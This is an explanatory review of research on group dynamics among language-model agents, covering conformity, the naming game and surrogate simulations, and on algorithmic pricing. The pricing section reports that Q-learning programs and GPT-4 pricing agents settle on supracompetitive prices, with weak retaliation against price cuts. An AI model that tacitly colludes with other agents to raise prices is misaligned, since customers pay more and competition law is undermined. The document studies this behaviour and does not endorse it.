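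The choice of language models probably matters less. The two studies used mostly different models, but both included Llama 3.1 8B, and most of the others were similar in size. The messages differed more. Dhayalkar's agents passed on a number in a fixed sentence and heard from one neighbour at a time, while El and colleagues' agents wrote two-sentence arguments and read messages from all their neighbours.

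The most important difference is what the researchers were predicting. In the three-agent example, A moves to 0.7 after one round if the agents form a chain and to 0.4 if they form a triangle, so predicting A's next opinion requires knowing the network. But both groups end at 0.4, so the network doesn't help predict the final average. Dhayalkar's result for the final average is therefore what balanced averaging predicts, and isn't evidence against it. In that theory, connectivity affects how *fast* a group agrees. The evidence against averaging comes from the drift and from the updates that leave the range.

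A network can still affect the final average if the most influential agents hold unusual opinions, as when B stopped listening. Dhayalkar tried something similar by fixing up to 10 per cent of the simulated agents at a confidence of 0.95. This moved the final average by at most 0.15, whereas a committed minority of 2 per cent was enough to convert some groups in the naming game. Dhayalkar's fixed agents prevented agreement instead. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs reaching consensus fell from 100 per cent to zero.

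El and colleagues give one example in which the network does seem to have determined the result. On the same question, groups on a random network kept their opening majority in all four runs, and groups on a square grid switched sides in all four. They say such cases are uncommon. The grid also had no unfriendly ties, so the cause could be the friendly and unfriendly labels rather than the pattern of connections. An experimenter could separate the two by making every tie friendly and changing only who is connected to whom. If this changes which agents switch sides but not the final averages, both studies are right about what they measured.

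## Can measurements on single agents predict the behaviour of a large group?

Measurements on single agents can predict what a large group will do, as long as each agent in the group sees the same kind of information as the agent did in the measurement. For example, the influence of one neighbour is a poor guide to the influence of several. Predicting the group from single-agent measurements, when it works, saves a lot of money, because letting 1,000 agents reconsider ten times each takes 10,000 requests to a language model, while a few hundred may be enough to fit a rule for one agent.

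### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies groups of agents that choose between two meaningless options, k and z. At each step, one randomly selected agent sees a list of all the other agents' current choices and then chooses which option to support. The agents have no memory, and the prompt contains no instruction to agree.

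Let *m* again be the group's average opinion, with k counted as +1 and z as −1. The probability that an agent chooses k was close to

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1].

De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. At *β* = 0 an agent picks either option with equal probability, and at a very high *β* it nearly always joins the majority. Their rule is the mean-field magnet rule without a leaning, and it fitted nine of the ten language models. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against small majorities.

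A majority holds steady when agents choose k exactly as often as the group already holds it. The group's share of k is (1 + *m*)/2, and setting P(*m*) equal to that gives

*m* = tanh(*βm*).

For *β* = 1.5, we can solve the equation by putting a guess into the right-hand side and repeatedly feeding the answer back in. Starting from 1, we get 0.905, 0.876, 0.865 and 0.861, settling at about 0.86, which means that about 93 per cent of the group ends up on one side. An even split also solves the equation, but it doesn't last. If one side reaches 60 per cent by chance, the next agent joins it with a probability of 65 per cent, so the majority tends to grow.

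The threshold is again *β* = 1. Because tanh(*x*) is smaller than *x* for every positive *x*, tanh(*βm*) is smaller than *m* for every positive *m* when *β* is 1 or less, so no majority can last.

Full agreement requires a higher *β*. At *β* = 1.5, an agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other option about 5 per cent of the time. The probability of this is about e^(−2*β*), so a unanimous group of *N* agents produces about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters a round. That is fewer than one if *β* is above ½ ln *N*, which is about 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations.

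For most of the language models, *β* also falls as the group grows, so at some size it drops below the rising threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. In 20 runs with 50 agents, groups based on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always agreed within ten rounds, and groups based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. They also let a divided group of 150 Llama agents split into its two camps, and let those camps split in turn. The groups stopped splitting once they were small enough.

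The published version, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, compares these limits with the size of informal human groups. The comparison is loose because the human figure, about 200, comes from research on how many relationships people can maintain, not from people choosing between k and z.

In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo says that a single measured number is enough to predict how a whole group will behave. This is true only for a group of a given size, because *β* changes with the size. Someone who measured it with a list of 50 opinions would have to measure it again with a list of 500. This is still easy, since the experimenter can make up the list and show it to one agent.

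### When agents favour one option

The choice between k and z is unusual in that agents hardly care which one wins. When De Marzo and colleagues offered "yes" and "no" instead, the language models preferred "yes" so strongly that the rule no longer fitted. A follow-up by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, adds a bias *h* to the rule:

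P(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

A group can now get stuck on the option that its members like less. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, so an agent that sees an even split picks its favourite 69 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group starts on the other option, conformity outweighs the bias, and about 94 per cent stay there. If *h* is 0.3, the majority for the other option shrinks slowly at first, then collapses, and nearly everyone ends up on the favourite. In a very large group, the boundary between these two outcomes is

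*h* = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

which is about 0.27 when *β* is 2.

The researchers estimated *β* and *h* for nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". They then tested the boundary on real groups of 50 agents, using 20 random pairs for each language model. They ran each pair ten times, starting with 95 per cent of the agents on the less favoured side. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay on that side, and groups outside it moved to the favoured one. With Gemma 3 27B, for example, groups that started on "fossil fuels" always moved to "renewable energy", as the rule predicts. More than 60 per cent of Gemma's pairs lay inside the boundary, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

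This is a good test because the researchers fitted the rule to single choices and then predicted the outcome of hundreds of choices in a row. The conditions also favoured the prediction, because the agents saw only a list of labels in both the individual measurements and the group runs, and none could argue for its opinion. The follow-up calls a group "misaligned" if it settles against its own bias. For cats and dogs that is harmless, so the percentages don't show how often a group would adopt a dangerous position.

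### How group size changes a bias

In the naming game described earlier, agents meet in pairs and never see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a two-word version to study how the result depends on the number of agents.

Flint and colleagues measured single agents almost completely. An agent remembers up to five meetings, and each meeting has four possible results because the agent and its partner each say one of two words, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible histories. For each history, they read off the probability that the language model would choose each word next. They could then simulate groups of any size by looking up these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of groups that ran on the language models directly.

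The study covered eleven pairs of words and four language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. In groups of 24, interaction amplified some of the agents' initial preferences, created new ones and reversed others. Llama agents initially preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often than that preference would suggest. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups mostly chose "African". Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups settled on "gay".

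A standard naming game in which every agent has a fixed bias can only amplify that bias. The other two effects come from the kind of uneven response to past meetings that Ashery and colleagues found with Q and M, so an experimenter who tested agents only before their first meeting would miss both effects. QwQ-32B had no initial preference in any of the pairs, yet its groups developed preferences of very different strengths.

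Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 60 per cent with 3 agents to 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000. In a small group, a few random early choices can decide the outcome. If each agent's first choice is a coin flip, chance typically moves the opening split about 16 percentage points from even with 10 agents but only 1.6 with 1,000, so a small, steady bias towards one word has more time to affect the outcome in the larger group.

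The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Pairs of Llama agents always agreed on the same word from "short" and "tall", so two agents were enough, while QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a tester using four agents would have predicted the wrong word. City St George's, Flint's university, concludes that testers should try a range of group sizes.

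For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with a mean-field equation. Let *xₖ* be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, where each of the 1,365 histories is a state. Then

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*),

where *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term counts agents that leave state *k*, and the second counts those that arrive.

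The shares stop changing if all agents remember only the same word. To find out whether such an agreement is stable, the researchers asked what happens if a few agents remember something else. For most combinations of words and language model, either only agreement on the stronger word was stable, so large groups could settle only on that word, or agreement on either word was stable and the starting point decided between them. All agents begin with empty memories, and from there the group moves to the stronger word. A large group that already used the weaker word by convention might keep it, so the outcome is "certain" only for groups that start with empty memories.

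The equation also explains a failure to agree. Large Llama groups never settled between "less" and "more", because neither agreement was stable.

Larger groups agree less easily in De Marzo and colleagues' study but more predictably in Flint and colleagues' naming game, because the agents see different things. In the first, agents read a list that gets longer with every agent that joins, so the task itself changes. In the naming game, an agent sees only its own last five meetings however large the group is, so the same 1,365 measurements work at every size. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and biases still grew with group size. They assumed throughout that all agents run on the same language model and that any two can meet.

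### Simulating a large group on a laptop

A table of every possible history is practical only in very simple games. For richer simulations, Itkin fits a surrogate, a simple rule that stands in for the language model. The modeller first checks that the group result depends on the agents' behaviour, which Okun's law in EconAgent does not. The modeller then asks the language model for a few hundred to a few thousand decisions in varied situations, using the simulation's own prompts, and fits a rule with two to twelve parameters to the answers. An ordinary laptop can run large numbers of copies of this rule. Collecting 6,000 household decisions for EconAgent cost 67 cents.

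Itkin also worked out when a modeller can replace the whole group with one average agent. Suppose every household sees the same inflation figure and, given that figure, works with a probability of 80 per cent. The average agent predicts that 80 per cent of households will work. The actual share differs from this by chance, typically by √(0.8 × 0.2/*N*) for *N* households. That is 4 percentage points for 100 households, 2 for 400 and 0.4 for 10,000. The error shrinks as 1/√*N* whatever the relationship between inflation and work, because every household responds to the same figure.

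Now suppose that inflation is 2 per cent, but half the households think it is 1 per cent and half think it is 3. If a household's probability of working is 50 per cent when it thinks inflation is 1 per cent, 80 when it thinks 2 and 90 when it thinks 3, then 70 per cent of households will work. A model based on the average household, which sees inflation of 2 per cent, still gives 80. Adding a million households would not reduce this error. If the three probabilities had been 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the misreadings would have cancelled out. The error persists because households perceive different inflation rates and their probability of working does not rise in a straight line with the rate they perceive.

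If the households' misreadings have a variance of *σ*², the lasting error is about

*b* = ½ *f*″(*g*)*σ*²,

where *f* is the response, *g* is the true signal and *f*″ measures how sharply the response curves. The misreadings also cause a random error of √(*v*/*N*), where *v* is the variance they produce in the responses. The two errors are equal when

*N*\* = *v*/*b*².

Below this size, predictions for larger groups are clearly more accurate. Above it, they hardly improve.

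Itkin applied this to household decisions made by a DeepSeek model. Willingness to work levelled off as the signal rose, which gave a lasting error of 0.018 (1.8 percentage points) and an *N*\* of about 29. Spending responded almost linearly, with an *N*\* of about 25,000. In simulations, the error for work stayed at 0.018 from 100 to 3,200 households, while the error for spending kept falling. The estimate of 29 is rough, since Itkin got about 140 for the same decisions by reading the turning point off the simulated errors.

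Itkin predicted that individual misreadings would average out for both decisions. The prediction for work was one of the two failures mentioned earlier, and the explanation from curvature came afterwards. The second failure concerned misreadings shared by whole communities, where the error depends on the number of communities rather than the number of agents. Itkin expected the error to fall by a factor of 4 between 5 and 80 communities, but it fell by a factor of only 1.93. Curvature accounts for this too, since the formula gives 2.0 with the curvature already measured and no new fitting.

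In thirteen sets of decisions by language models from five companies, the lasting error ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018. The limit of 29 therefore applies to one model making one kind of decision, and other agents may have a far higher limit or practically none. A modeller can also avoid the lasting error by simulating every household with its own misreading, but must know how the misreadings vary.

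Some of what a group does depends on things that can't be measured on single agents. In the original study of Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents, 13 agents heard about a party by word of mouth. Itkin's surrogates spread the news to about 7 agents if each has 4 acquaintances and to about 19 if each has 10, but Itkin did not have the town's actual network. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, surrogate traders copied one another much as the language models did. But whether prices had the extreme swings of a real market depended on how strongly each trade moved the price, which can't be measured by questioning traders.

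### Why do some large groups fail to agree?

Itkin repeated De Marzo and colleagues' measurement on six mostly newer models, using their original prompt. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B followed slim majorities less reliably as the list of opinions grew. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model showed no decline. Itkin argues that a limit on group size can exist only if *β* falls to 1 as the list gets longer, because the threshold is 1 for every *N*. By this argument, the three models that showed no decline have no limit.

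The threshold for a lasting majority does not rise with *N*, but the threshold for full agreement does, as ½ ln *N*. DeepSeek's *β* was steady at about 1.9, which exceeds that threshold only in groups of up to about 45 agents. In larger groups, the rule predicts that about 97 per cent of agents will hold the same option at any time. That is enough for a vote, but not for a shared system that a single agent on the wrong setting can break.

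Itkin's limits are also higher for the models both studies tested, at about 900 agents for GPT-4o, compared with 80 in the original study, and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 1,000. The looser standard probably explains part of the gap. Itkin does not claim to match the original figures, and acknowledges that the method overestimates *β* in small groups.

To find the cause of the decline, Itkin added a sentence that told GPT-4o how many agents held each option. Its *β* then stopped falling with group size. Itkin infers that GPT-4o has trouble detecting a slim majority in a long list. However, in a control experiment that asked only which option was more common, GPT-4o did about equally well at every group size, which seems to count against this explanation. De Marzo and colleagues also found no major effect of list length in simple counting tasks. Perhaps GPT-4o can find the majority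 in a long list but doesn't reliably do so when asked which option to support. In either case, the limit depends on the prompt as well as the language model, since one extra sentence removed it.

### One neighbour or several?

The studies so far measured agents in the situation they would face in the group. Yang tested what happens when the measurement situation differs from the group situation. In the first measurement, Yang showed an agent one neighbour's rating of a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, and recorded how far the agent's own rating moved for each point that the neighbour's rating changed. In the second, Yang measured how far an agent moved towards a group whose members argued in ordinary sentences. Yang then ran written discussions among six agents, five times for each language model, and recorded how far apart their opinions were at the end.

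| Model | Pull of one neighbour's rating | Pull of a group's arguments | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

Claude's groups converged most and DeepSeek's least, the opposite of what one would expect from the first column. The pull of one neighbour may not be social, because an impersonal number moved the agents about as far as a neighbour's opinion did.

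The pull of a group predicted the outcome much better. Across sixteen language models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70, so groups with a stronger pull usually ended in closer agreement. A correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variation (0.70² = 0.49). One clear exception was Mixtral 8x22B, which moved a long way towards the group in the measurement but stayed divided in the discussions. Of the five models in the table, the same ones converged when the network was sparser or when there were ten agents. Yang did not test larger groups, so it is still unknown whether the measurement predicts what a hundred agents will do.

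These results are a problem for additive models, in which each neighbour makes its own contribution and the agent responds to the total or the average. The averaging equations are additive, and so is the magnet rule when all ties are friendly. In these models, five neighbours who share an opinion must pull an agent at least as hard as one of them would alone, apart from ceiling effects. But one neighbour moved DeepSeek by 0.43, while a group hardly moved it.

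However, Yang changed both the number of neighbours and the form of their messages. When neighbours sent ratings, going from one neighbour to five raised the pull from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5, which is consistent with additive models. When a single neighbour sent a written argument, the pull was 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and 0.27 for DeepSeek. Their groups are in the same order, so the form of the message may explain much of the reversal. But DeepSeek's pull fell from 0.27 with one written argument to about 0.01 with several, which is hard to explain with an additive model.

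Yang's broader evidence is a correlation of −0.48 between the two kinds of pull in fifteen language models. Chance alone would produce such a result about 7 per cent of the time, and Yang calls it only suggestive. The evidence is weaker still because Yang's argument assumes that all the models combine their neighbours' influence in the same way. For example, if one model adds up the influence, its pull might rise from 0.1 with one neighbour to 0.5 with five, while the pull of a model that averages it stays at 0.3. The first model's pull is then the smaller of the two with one neighbour and the larger with five, even though both models are additive.

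A cleaner test would use written arguments throughout and add neighbours one at a time, all with the same opinion. If the pull on an agent fell as neighbours were added, no additive model could describe the result. Yang suggests that agents may respond to how much their neighbours agree with one another, which would require a different kind of equation.

### Do agents ever move away from their neighbours?

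If agents moved away from neighbours they disagreed with, a group could split into hostile camps without anyone instructing it to. Yang gave agents strong opinions and confronted them with a hostile neighbour. All five leading models moved towards the neighbour or stayed where they were. Yang concludes that groups of such agents don't polarise on their own.

In Dhayalkar's smaller models, by contrast, up to 24 per cent of updates moved away from the peer, though some of these may be drift. Both findings can be true, because Yang describes a model's overall tendency and Dhayalkar counts single updates. For example, an agent that moves 10 points closer to its peer in each of eight exchanges and 5 points away in each of two still moves an average of 7 points closer per exchange. El and colleagues' agents also usually moved towards their neighbours, even unfriendly ones.

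Some whole models are exceptions, though. In Yang's measurements, Llama 3.1 70B had a group pull of −0.10, so it moved slightly away from the group. That may be noise, but in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo also tended to go against small majorities. Yang's finding is therefore good evidence about the average response of five leading models from 2026, but not a general rule for language models.

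## Did models of learning algorithms predict how pricing software behaves?

Pricing software is one of the few cases where researchers can compare a toy model of interacting agents with real market data. In simulations, simple learning programs that compete as sellers end up charging well above the competitive price. In Germany, petrol stations' profit margins rose where neighbouring competitors had all adopted pricing software. The model predicted the direction correctly, but researchers still disagree about what keeps prices high in the simulation, and the German data don't show how the stations' software works.

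### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar products that cost 1 each to make. Both set a new price every round, and neither can send messages. Out of 100 customers, the number who buy from seller 1 is

100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices and the final 1 accounts for customers who buy nothing. Three pairs of prices show what is at stake.

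| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices (Nash equilibrium) | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Monopoly prices (best for the two together) | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Seller 1 undercuts the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each seller gains by undercutting the other, and both lose if they both do it. Suppose that a seller values each round's profit at *δ* times the previous round's, and that a single undercut brings back competitive prices for ever. Keeping to the monopoly price is then at least as good if

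33.8/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 41.2 + 22.3*δ*/(1 − *δ*), that is, if *δ* is about 0.39 or more.

Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor *δ* to 0.95, so both high and competitive prices can be equilibria. Theory doesn't predict which a pair of learning programs will reach.

The programs start out knowing nothing about demand or about each other. They use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier, but with a separate score for every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the round before. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After a program charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit of *π* and arrives in situation *s*′, it changes one score:

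new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × (best score in *s*′)].

The learning rate *α* was 0.15 in the main experiment. If the old score is 600, the profit 30 and the best score in the next situation 620, the new score is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603. Because the update includes the value of the next situation, a program can learn that a price cut raises profit now but reduces it later.

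The programs also have to experiment, so they start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. In the main experiment, they still chose at random about 14 per cent of the time after 500,000 rounds. The researchers ran each pair until neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

They measured the result as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

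which is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. A pair that earned 32 each would score (32 − 22.3)/(33.8 − 22.3), or 84 per cent. The programs in the main experiment averaged 85 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the averages ran from 70 to 90 per cent. Adding competitors lowered the figure to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

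### Do the programs punish price cuts?

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain because undercutting would bring retaliation. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of pricing programs had settled on a price, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow the strategies they had learned. When the settled price was 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54. Prices usually returned to their original level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

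Programs with no memory can't retaliate, and programs that care little about the future have little to fear from retaliation, so neither should collude. With *δ* at 0.35, the profit measure fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse list of prices could account for about 12 of those points. Programs without memory did only slightly better. If the high prices came merely from bad learning, they should have appeared in these cases too.

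Other economists still suspected that the programs were learning badly. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the score of the price it has just charged. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted programs also work out what every other price would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the disagreement came from how programs experiment. They argued that programs that try out prices mechanically may get stuck on high ones by mistake, while programs that experiment at random learn genuine collusion.

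The most thorough check so far suggests that the retaliation is real but does not fully account for the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off the learning and examined the finished programs. The average price was about 1.775, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profit hardly changes as prices approach the monopoly level, so two sellers at that price collect about 86 per cent of the extra profit, which agrees well with the original result. The response to a forced price cut also looked the same as before.

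But when one program was forced to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had earlier reported the same result. A cartel has no obvious reason to punish a member for charging more. In 914 pairs, the programs also ended up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, whichever of the 225 situations they started from. These programs would have returned there after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is not evidence that they had a rule for responding to price cuts.

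This last finding fits either interpretation. Calvano and colleagues had seen much the same in 92 per cent of their runs and took it to mean that the programs restart cooperation no matter what interrupted it, but a forgiving cartel would do the same.

The profit from cheating is a better test, because punishment deters cheating only if it makes cheating unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-round price cut loses money in 92 per cent of pairs. They then calculated the best plan against each program's actual partner, including plans that keep departing from the old prices. The best plan earned 17.5 per cent more on average, and both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. After a one-round cut, a program returns to its usual pricing rule and takes part in the price war that follows. A better plan takes advantage of how the partner reacts,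 but the programs never find one because they stop experimenting.

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their pairs were in equilibrium during normal play, with an average loss of only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier check considered only one change at a time, and only in situations that normally arise, in which case both results can be right. Training also explains part of the gap. When they trained five pairs until behaviour settled, as in the original study, the available gain fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but some gain was still available in all five. The programs seem to deter the simplest kind of cheating but miss the kind that would be profitable.

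### Could this happen outside a simulation?

In the main experiment, learning took 850,000 rounds on average at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the version that *Management Science* published online in June 2026, they argue that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm trying to make a profit. They also object that the simulated competitors use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. A firm would have little reason to keep using Q-learning, since the first alternative pricing rule they considered did better. Competitors would probably need an explicit agreement, which is already illegal, to match their software this closely.

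Calvano and colleagues had conceded much of the point about speed, but noted that prices begin to rise long before learning ends and that firms could train their software in advance. Advance training is of limited help, because the programs learn to deal with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had learned with different partners, the profit measure dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. With learning still on, the new pairs recovered most of the loss in tens of thousands of rounds, less than a tenth of the original time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso left learning off, and prices for new pairs stayed only 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

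Faster algorithms weaken the objection about time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn collusive prices much sooner in the same market, with each seller responding as well as possible to the other, but only in some runs. Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* gives conditions under which another family of learning algorithms will reach a collusive scheme with positive probability. Den Boer and Meylahn themselves have proved that a specific algorithm can learn to collude, so the dispute is about whether algorithms that firms would plausibly use can do the same.

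Some evidence also suggests that sellers needn't be identical to collude. Calvano and colleagues gave one seller much lower costs than the other, and the profit measure fell only from 85 to 71 per cent. Siegieda (2026) gave simulated sellers unequal memories and found that this made collusion more stable. Neither change is as large as pairing two unrelated kinds of software.

The results depend more on other settings, such as how many prices sellers can choose from. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), sellers took turns to set prices. They settled into collusion when they had few prices to choose from, but with many they increasingly went through uneven price cycles that were still above the competitive level. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations, going from 15 prices to 100 lowered the average price from 64 to 24 per cent of the way from the competitive level to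 the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues made the same change, and their sellers still earned 70 per cent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Some of this difference comes from measuring profits instead of prices, since two sellers whose prices were 24 per cent of the way up would earn about 37 per cent of the extra profit. Training may explain the rest, because sellers with 100 prices have to learn a million scores instead of 3,375, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million rounds however many prices there were.

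*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learners don't collude if they experiment enough. It also points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. This may be the most serious gap for a regulator, because the simulations describe Q-learners exactly but are only an analogy for other pricing algorithms.

### Petrol stations in Germany

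Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. They had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes, in each station's behaviour. For example, if a station suddenly goes from four price changes a day to ten, software has probably taken over. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, though it must have misclassified some stations.

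Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might adopt it in response to local market changes that also affect its margin. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A headquarters decision makes adoption more likely at every station of the brand and is much less likely to reflect conditions in any one station's local market.

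Margins rose after stations adopted the software only if they had local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. In the abstract of an early version of the study, from 2020, Assad and colleagues reported that margins in these areas rose 28 per cent when both stations adopted and did not change when only one did.

The pattern rules out some simpler explanations. If the software were just better than a manager at judging what drivers will pay, or cheaper to use, stations without competitors should have gained too. A general rise in margins would also have appeared in places where only one station, or none, adopted the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, concludes more cautiously that adoption may have softened competition.

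Two programs that had learned to keep prices up together would produce this pattern, but so would several other mechanisms. Software that instantly matches any price cut would remove the reason to undercut, without any learning. Two stations that bought from the same supplier might have received coordinated prices. Or each program might have misjudged demand because the other was changing its prices at the same time. The simulation therefore offers a possible explanation of the German margins, but it has not been confirmed.

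Plain Q-learning is unlikely to explain the higher margins, given how quickly they appeared. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* compares the simulation's million or so rounds with a market in which prices change about once an hour, where a million rounds would take 114 years. The higher margins had appeared by 2020, at most three years, or about 26,000 hourly price changes, after the software became widely available. Programs already trained elsewhere might just have had time to adjust to new partners, but programs starting from scratch would not have had enough.

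More price data may not show whether pricing software has learned to retaliate against price cuts, because if no one cuts prices, the data can't show how the software would respond. Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators who suspect collusion obtain the software and test it in a simulated copy of the market. An investigator could then force a price cut and a price rise, and run the program against one it hasn't encountered before. If it punished only cuts, whichever program it faced, the case for learned retaliation would be far stronger.

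Other evidence from markets and laboratories is consistent with the German study but doesn't identify a mechanism either. In an experiment that mixed people with algorithms, Werner (2025) found that algorithms weakened competition among three sellers if most of them used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Adams and colleagues reported in 2026 that American "AI pricing" jobs have grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Firms that hire AI specialists probably differ from others in many ways, so the software may not be the reason their markups grew faster.

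### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent knew its own costs, saw the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a computer program. To check GPT-4's competence, the researchers first had it run a monopoly, and it found the best price in all three trials.

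They gave pairs of agents one of two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that profit was the goal and warned against doing anything to undermine it. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each, but the profit prompt led to much higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price. Agents given the profit prompt earned close to the monopoly profit. Under the undercutting prompt, average profit was 28.6, which is 55 per cent on Calvano and colleagues' measure. Agents given the profit prompt also said, in 20 trials out of 20, that undercutting sells more, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the result.

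When one agent of each kind was paired with the other, prices were again above the competitive level, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A shop owner could plausibly write either prompt without thinking about competition law, but the choice would affect how much customers pay.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents were setting prices to avoid a price war. They rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The notes do influence prices, but the effect is small next to a monopolist's markup of 0.92, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war. The researchers also blanked the agent's other notes, which may account for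 part of the change.

They also found signs of retaliation, but it looks too weak to deter price cuts. With the profit prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 that its competitor had cut in the previous round, and the effect then roughly halved each round. A seller that drops its price from 1.925 to 1.662 for one round and then restores it gains about 7.4 at once. By the demand formula, retaliation of the measured size would cost it only about 2.6 over all later rounds. Agents might react more sharply to a large cut than to the everyday changes behind this estimate. If they don't, the expectation of a price war, or plain caution, keeps prices up more than actual punishment does.

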